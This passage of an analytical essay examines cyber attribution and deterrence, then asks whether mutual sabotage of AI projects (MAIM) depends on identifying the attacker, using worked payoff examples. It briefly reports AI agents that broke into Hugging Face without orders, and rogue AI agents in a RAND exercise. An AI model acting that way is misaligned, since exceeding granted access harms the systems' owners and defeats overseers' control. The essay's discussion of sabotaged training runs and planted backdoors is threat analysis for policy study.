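where *C* is the cost of blaming an attacker that is not vulnerable, *g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable one and *n* is the cost of silence. With invented values of 12 for *C*, 6 for *g* and 3 for *n*, the victim has to be more than 50 percent sure. If public anger raises the cost of silence to 9, it needs to be only about 17 percent sure. The evidence has not changed, but the government has become much readier to blame somebody.

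The attacker does a similar calculation. If it is vulnerable but the victim seems too unsure to blame it, its only risk is that the victim knows more than it appears to. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of this is above one third, the same threshold as in the simple rule. An attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's attribution is.

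Tolerating an attack is therefore the victim's best choice in two situations. In one, the victim knows that blame would not hurt the attacker, and an accusation would harm the victim more than silence would. In the other, the victim isn't sure enough that the attacker is vulnerable, so an accusation is too risky. Edwards and colleagues place Syria in the first situation. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack, though it probably knew who was responsible. They give a similar explanation for why Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare earth exports to put pressure on Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain.

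These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, because Edwards and colleagues partly infer the victims' beliefs from their actions and neither attack was a cyberattack. Still, the game explains why victims keep quiet even when they know who attacked them, which the attribution problem cannot explain.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that better attribution rarely helps a victim deter an attacker, and that reducing the gain from attacking or increasing the loss from being blamed does more good. But they expect peace to be more stable if both sides can attribute attacks well. A state that cannot tell who is attacking it, or whether the attacker is vulnerable, is likely to become a victim and may decide to strike first because it has little to lose.

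Attackers also doubt whether a defender can trace an attack and retaliate. Governments have an incentive to exaggerate both their cyber weapons and their ability to trace attacks, and rivals cannot observe tests of either as they could a nuclear test. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) therefore model a defender's threats as cheap talk, meaning claims that the defender can make without spending or risking anything and that the attacker cannot verify.

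### Is the attribution problem overstated?

Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), argues that attribution is easiest where it matters most. If an attack does great harm, the victim will spend more to find the attacker and be more willing to punish it. Very harmful attacks also tend to be complicated. They need more people and preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake and leaves fewer suspects. Small, simple attacks are hard to deter because tracing and punishing each one is not worth the expense.

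The chance of correct blame rises with the stakes. An attack worth 10 to the attacker might carry a 70 percent chance of a penalty of 30, while one worth 1 carries a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 3. The expected penalty is 21 for the larger attack, which is more than the attack is worth, but only 0.15 for the smaller one, which is less. An attacker facing those odds would carry out many minor attacks and no major ones, which is roughly what states have experienced.

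Lindsay's argument fits Rid and Buchanan's finding that investigators get more resources when the damage is greater. The argument is weaker when the victim does not notice the attack, as with Stuxnet, which was complex and important to its victim. Complexity also narrows the list of suspects less than it did in 2015, because AI models can now supply some of the skill.

Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues instead that a victim may not need to identify its attacker. Coercion means harming somebody to change their behavior. A coercer has to reveal what change it wants, which also reveals an interest it values, and the victim can threaten that interest. In Blagden's example, if an unidentified NATO country attacked Russia, Russia could retaliate against something that all NATO countries value, and the attacker would suffer along with the rest.

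Blagden suggests that if several interests seem to be at stake, the victim should rank them and start with the one the attack advanced most. A suspect could show its innocence by giving up whatever it stood to gain, and the victim would then move on to the next interest. A suspect that kept the benefit would invite retaliation.

Blagden's example is Iran's response to Stuxnet. Iran could not be sure which country had attacked it, but the possible culprits shared an interest in the security of America's Middle Eastern allies. Blagden says Iran appears to have retaliated against Israel through Hezbollah and Hamas, and against the United States and Saudi Arabia through cyberattacks. Blagden thinks Iran failed to deter Stuxnet because it was too weak militarily, not because the attackers were anonymous.

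Punishing a whole group can give each member less reason to refrain from attacking. Suppose that after any attack, the victim punishes everyone in a group with a shared interest once, however many of them attacked. A member that sees a 70 percent chance of someone else attacking expects a 70 percent chance of punishment even if it does nothing. Attacking raises that chance by only 30 percentage points. If the penalty is 30, attacking adds 9 to the expected penalty, so an attack that gains the member 10 is still worthwhile. The threat works much better if the group is usually peaceful or its members can restrain one another.

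Blagden concedes that punishing innocent states is morally questionable and can create new enemies, but says it may still be worthwhile if the stakes are high and the victim is powerful enough, conditions that many victims don't meet. Blagden also concedes that hackers who want only money or amusement may reveal no political interest that the victim could threaten, and that a third party can stage an attack that seems to serve somebody else. An innocent suspect might also refuse to give up a benefit merely because a rival demanded it.

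Stuxnet is also an awkward example because its makers wanted to break centrifuges and made no demand. Blagden replies that they used the damage for coercion elsewhere. But sabotage can succeed without changing the victim's mind. The victim can still ask who benefits, although this gives it a list of suspects and not necessarily an interest it can threaten.

### Correct blame, failed deterrence

States have often identified an attacker correctly and then failed to deter it from attacking again. After the United States blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, North Korea carried out WannaCry, a malware attack that disrupted health services in several countries in 2017. In October 2016, the United States publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. Russia launched NotPetya eight months later and the SolarWinds operation after that.

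In several such cases the penalty was probably too small. If an attacker gains 10 from an attack and loses 5 to retaliation, even certain attribution won't deter it. Edwards and colleagues describe the American sanctions after the Sony attack as largely symbolic. North Korea had no comparable target for the United States to hit in return, and a much harsher response risked escalation. In December 2016, President Obama doubted that "public shaming" would work on Russia.

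Even when a government knows who attacked it, it still has to decide how severely to respond. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that an attacker's culpability is hard to judge because cyber operations have several stages and purposes and cause harm indirectly. Retaliation is supposed to be timely, clear and proportionate, and a government will struggle to achieve all three while it is still debating what the attacker intended.

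Exposing attackers sometimes seems to restrain them. By mid-2016, two years after the United States indicted five Chinese officers, a security company reported a steep fall in Chinese commercial spying. Edwards and colleagues suggest that China may have been vulnerable to blame in this case. Other explanations are possible, including that China decided to spy more carefully.

Nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevented, because they never happened. Blagden observes that no major power had suffered a mass-casualty cyberattack by December 2019, and thinks fear of retaliation is part of the reason. But the reason could instead be that such attacks are difficult or that no capable state wanted to carry one out. Most of the known failures of deterrence involved less severe attacks, so they provide little evidence of whether states can deter mass-casualty ones.

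More recent proposals rely less on any single threat. Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that defense and resilience alone are not enough and looks for ways to hold attackers accountable. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* treats deterrence as the cumulative effect of prevention and responses tailored to each adversary and repeated over time. This approach is closer to how governments behave, but it makes failure harder to recognize because a government can describe any new attack as a setback in a longer campaign.

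## Does deterrence by sabotage of AI projects need attribution?

Under MAIM, the would-be attacker makes the threats, so it may prefer that nobody can prove what it did. Critics and defenders of MAIM therefore disagree about whether poor attribution is a weakness of the scheme.

### The objection and the reply

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. The victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's own weapons would survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM fails four of the conditions, including clear attribution, and may fail the other three. They expect advanced AI to imitate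 other nations' coding styles and operating habits, and they ask whom a victim should punish if the attacker is an autonomous swarm with no clear operator.

In their September 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such objections judge MAIM "by the standards of retaliatory deterrence." Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project because the project looks dangerous, so it doesn't need to identify an attacker first. The project's builder only has to believe that somebody will probably sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that this risk can deter "regardless of whether the sabotage can be attributed."

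This is a good answer to the objection as Wildeford and Delaney wrote it. Their examples are of states using AI to attack somebody, whereas MAIM's threats are aimed at AI projects, and identifying the owner of a datacenter in Texas doesn't require forensic evidence. MIRI's seven conditions for successful deterrence, which concern red lines, credible threats and the builder's calculations, do not include attribution. Delaney's later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects the strongest arguments on both sides and does not list attribution among the objections.

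But Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the threat of retaliation might deter maiming attacks. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would be taking an enormous risk by sabotaging an American project. This second objection assumes the United States could tell who was responsible. The harder attribution is, the less China has to fear, so their first objection weakens their second.

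### What the builder and the saboteur each calculate

Some invented numbers make the reply easier to test. Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 100 if the builder finishes it. If *s* is the chance of successful sabotage, the builder's expected profit is

100 × (1 − *s*) − 20

which is positive only if *s* is below 80 percent. Nothing in the formula depends on who the saboteur is or whether the builder ever finds out.

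The saboteur weighs the gain from an attack against the risk of retaliation. If an attempt is worth 30 units to it, after allowing for the chance of failure, and retaliation would do it 60 units of harm, its expected gain is 30 − 60*b*, where *b* is the chance that the builder blames it and retaliates. It therefore attacks only if *b* is below one half.

Suppose two rivals could each attempt sabotage, and each attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of success. If *b* is 70 percent, neither tries, and the builder expects a profit of 80. If *b* is 30 percent, each rival expects to gain 12, so both attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. The builder would then expect to lose 4, so it doesn't start. In this example, poor attribution makes the threat of sabotage credible, which is a stronger point in MAIM's favor than the one Hendrycks and Khoja make.

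The same anonymity also gives rivals less reason to spare harmless projects. A rival that gains 10 from disrupting an ordinary commercial system will attack whenever *b* is below one sixth. Attacks on harmless projects can undo the deterrence. Suppose the builder can choose between the dangerous project and a safer one that also costs 20 but is worth only 60. If saboteurs stop 70 percent of dangerous projects and leave safer ones alone, the builder expects to gain 10 from the dangerous project and 40 from the safer one, so it chooses the safer one. If they stop 70 percent of both, the builder expects to lose 2 on the safer project and still gain 10 from the dangerous one, so it chooses the dangerous one.

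Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten sabotage only against especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that AI developers have a reason to choose other methods. This works only if states refrain from sabotaging projects that use those, and fear of retaliation is one of the few things that might make them hold back.

### Whether hidden sabotage can be a warning

The builder acts on what it believes *s* to be, and sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault may not change that belief. The saboteur could also misread the builder's response. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and ignores demands "despite intermediate escalations," other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions, but a builder that never noticed the escalations would look just as defiant.

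They answer that governments should talk first. They see early attacks as a way to send a message only when other communication has failed, and they don't think the red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that line is. But those threats come from a known government, while the target may not know who carried out the sabotage that is supposed to reinforce MAIM's threats.

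A saboteur can also tell the builder what it did. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of secrecy. Attackers keep a clandestine operation secret while they plan it and carry it out. Nearly all cyberattacks have to be clandestine, because a specific warning would let the victim fix the flaw. In a covert operation, attackers hide the sponsor. Whether to hide the sponsor is a political choice they can make after the attack, when they can stay silent, claim responsibility privately to the victim or claim it publicly.

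Poznansky and Perkoski expect attackers to stay silent when an operation works without the victim's cooperation, as spying, theft and physical damage do, because they may lose their access if they claim responsibility. They expect attackers to claim responsibility when they want the victim to change its behavior, because a claim shows that they could do the same again. Sabotage under MAIM is meant both to slow a project and to warn its builder. Slowing the project doesn't require the builder's cooperation, which favors silence, but the sabotage can only be a warning if the builder knows about it.

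A private claim of responsibility seems to suit MAIM best because, as Poznansky and Perkoski note, it lets a victim give in without public pressure to retaliate. Chinese diplomats could tell Washington that China had corrupted a training run, prove it by naming the altered files, and say what would happen if fully automated research resumed. The American government could then announce a delay for safety reasons. But a confession gives up the protection of anonymity. In the example above, a saboteur that confesses still gains overall only if the chance of retaliation stays below one half.

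The saboteur might send an anonymous message instead. During the 2014 attack on Sony, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace demanded that the studio cancel a film, and Poznansky and Perkoski say that the demand partly worked even though North Korea denied involvement. They think it worked because Sony knew the hackers had its files. A saboteur could likewise state an objection and prove access by leaving a note inside a training system. The builder still wouldn't know whom to negotiate with, or whether a deal with any one rival would stop the attacks.

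Delaney suggests that China could claim to have planted a backdoor in American training runs, whether or not it had, and that the United States might then hesitate to use its own models for sensitive work. A false claim could therefore have some of the effects of sabotage without any break-in.

Secret operations can sometimes send a message even when no one claims responsibility. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, cite Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an example. O'Rourke (2017), reviewing their work in *Article Review 76*, explains that they think covert action can show resolve because it uses up resources, risks escalation, and exposes a leader to political trouble at home. O'Rourke finds the case convincing overall but notes that open action involves more of all three, so a rival might take secrecy as a sign of weak commitment. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American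 attempts at regime change during the Cold War and 6 overt ones, and thinks the stakes in most of the covert cases were too low to justify sending troops.

O'Rourke also asks how the target is supposed to know that a covert operation is a signal. Recognizing the signal is even harder when the operation sabotages AI training, because the target may not know that an operation took place.

### Blaming the wrong rival

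Much of the debate about MAIM assumes only two countries. MIRI analyzes only the United States and China, and Delaney does the same for simplicity. An OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, also uses two nations to explain when a lagging state would attack the leader's AI. The lagging state has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but much more if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. With only two countries, a builder that is sure a foreign state sabotaged its project also knows which state did it.

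A third capable state could exploit the builder's doubt about who sabotaged its project. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. If Russia did so with tools copied from Chinese hackers, and the United States retaliated against a Chinese AI project, Russia would have slowed both competitors and might have started a conflict between them.

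The openness that MAIM recommends could make it easier to frame another country for sabotage. Suppose American investigators find Chinese-looking tools, which turn up in 80 percent of Chinese operations and, because of forgery, in 40 percent of Russian ones. If the investigators first thought the two countries equally likely to be responsible, they should now be 67 percent sure it was China. If China had publicly threatened to sabotage such projects, they might have started at 70 percent, and the same tools would make them 82 percent sure. A government that retaliates at 75 percent confidence would hold back in the first case and strike China in the second, even if Russia did it.

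Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss provocation by a third state, but they argue more generally that premature or mistaken escalation is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's agreed escalation ladders and regular talks would reduce it. Rivals would probably sabotage one another even without MAIM, and regular talks would give an accused government a chance to deny responsibility, though a guilty government would deny it too.

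The culprit may not be a state. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had no orders to do so. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Proper attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. Pruet and colleagues mention misattribution only in passing, saying AI may worsen it along with misperception and instability in a crisis.

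The danger of misattribution depends on how the builder responds to an attack. A builder that only repairs and hardens its systems can't retaliate against the wrong country. But Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. They call this risky, and one reason to agree is that it would make correct attribution essential.

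### If sabotage only causes delay

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined builder. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore the last good copy. A worm that destroys hardware would have to spread through different kinds of equipment run by different organizations, and staff could turn off the power. By Abecassis's account, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both carried on more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

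The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a builder. Suppose sabotage is certain, but it only raises the builder's costs from 20 to 40 and reduces the value of the finished system from 100 to 80. The builder still expects a profit of 40, so rivals would have to threaten more than 40 in additional harm to deter it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even a credible threat might fail, because a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. This argument is weaker before the project starts, when giving up saves the whole cost, and grows stronger as the state spends the money. A builder that has already spent 15 of the project's total cost of 20 can save only 5 by giving up, so it will continue unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 95 percent.

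The additional harm would have to come from punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Rivals wouldn't need forensics for this, but a state that openly threatens punishment tells the builder whom to retaliate against, so it gives up its anonymity just as the attacks become more severe. In the earlier example, a saboteur certain to face retaliation would need to gain more than 60 from stopping the project, rather than 30.

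Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project, because it could still slow a builder down or steer it toward less risky methods. They hope to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. They also don't believe that a state would press on at all costs if it expected such a strong response. Delaney is less sure, and puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. Delaney gets this estimate by multiplying a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

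The risk of retaliating against the wrong state is probably highest in the middle of the escalation ladder, where the builder knows that somebody attacked it but may not know who.

| Step | Does the builder know who did it? | Does a message get through? | Risk of misplaced retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Often not | None intended | Low, unless the builder mistakes it for an attack |
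| Covert sabotage | No, unless the saboteur confesses or slips up | Not if it passes for a fault | Low until the builder discovers it |
| Overt cyberattack | Not necessarily | Partly: the builder sees the damage but perhaps not the reason | High |
| Physical attack | Yes for a missile, perhaps not for hired criminals | Clear if the attacker is known | Low for a missile, high for hired criminals |
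| Broader hostilities | Usually, because threats have a sender | Clear | Low, but retaliation against the right state could lead to war |

Physical damage doesn't always reveal who ordered it. For example, Delaney suggests that China could covertly pay American criminals to cut a datacenter's cables or even blow it up.

Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers deals with a different kind of mistake, which a rival can make before any sabotage takes place and which better attribution would not fix. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or the United States might miss a new model architecture that matters far more than the number of chips.

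### What the remedies require

Inspections help with Arnold's problem and don't depend on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to verify the location of AI chips and use AI to help inspect datacenters. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat of sabotage as leverage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because without inspections a state can't tell when a rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, which outsiders can monitor more easily. An earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI. Inspections could create a new attribution problem if a training run failed soon after a rival's inspectors visited.

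An agreed escalation ladder needs attribution when an attack is meant as a message. Suppose the United States and China agree that interference with a datacenter's cooling means "stop." If the cooling at an American datacenter fails, the American government has to know whether China was responsible, because an attack by Russia, which never agreed to the code, would not carry that meaning. The two countries could promise to admit such attacks privately, but neither is likely to keep that promise if it expects retaliation.

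In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, which is close to the opposite of MAIM. Such a commitment would depend heavily on attribution, since a victim of sabotage would want to know whether the other side had broken its word. His strategy also calls for intelligence good enough to "attribute attacks" and for a secure ability to retaliate.

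In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a kind of restraint that needs no attribution, in which the United States demonstrates that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, giving them less reason to attack its projects. Delaney doubts that any promise could bind a country that had become dominant, but suggests adding a rule that American models must not help overthrow foreign governments.

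Resilience doesn't require attribution either, because spare capacity and well-defended datacenters limit the damage no matter who attacks. Mazarr centers his strategy on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities. Frelinger and Mueller present this as a way to avoid disaster on whatever path leads to advanced AI, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

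But resilience works against MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the options for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing datacenters, which would also make them harder for rivals to observe. In the example with two saboteurs, the builder gave up because the chance of successful sabotage was 84 percent. If better defenses cut that to 50 percent, the builder would expect a profit of 30 and go ahead.
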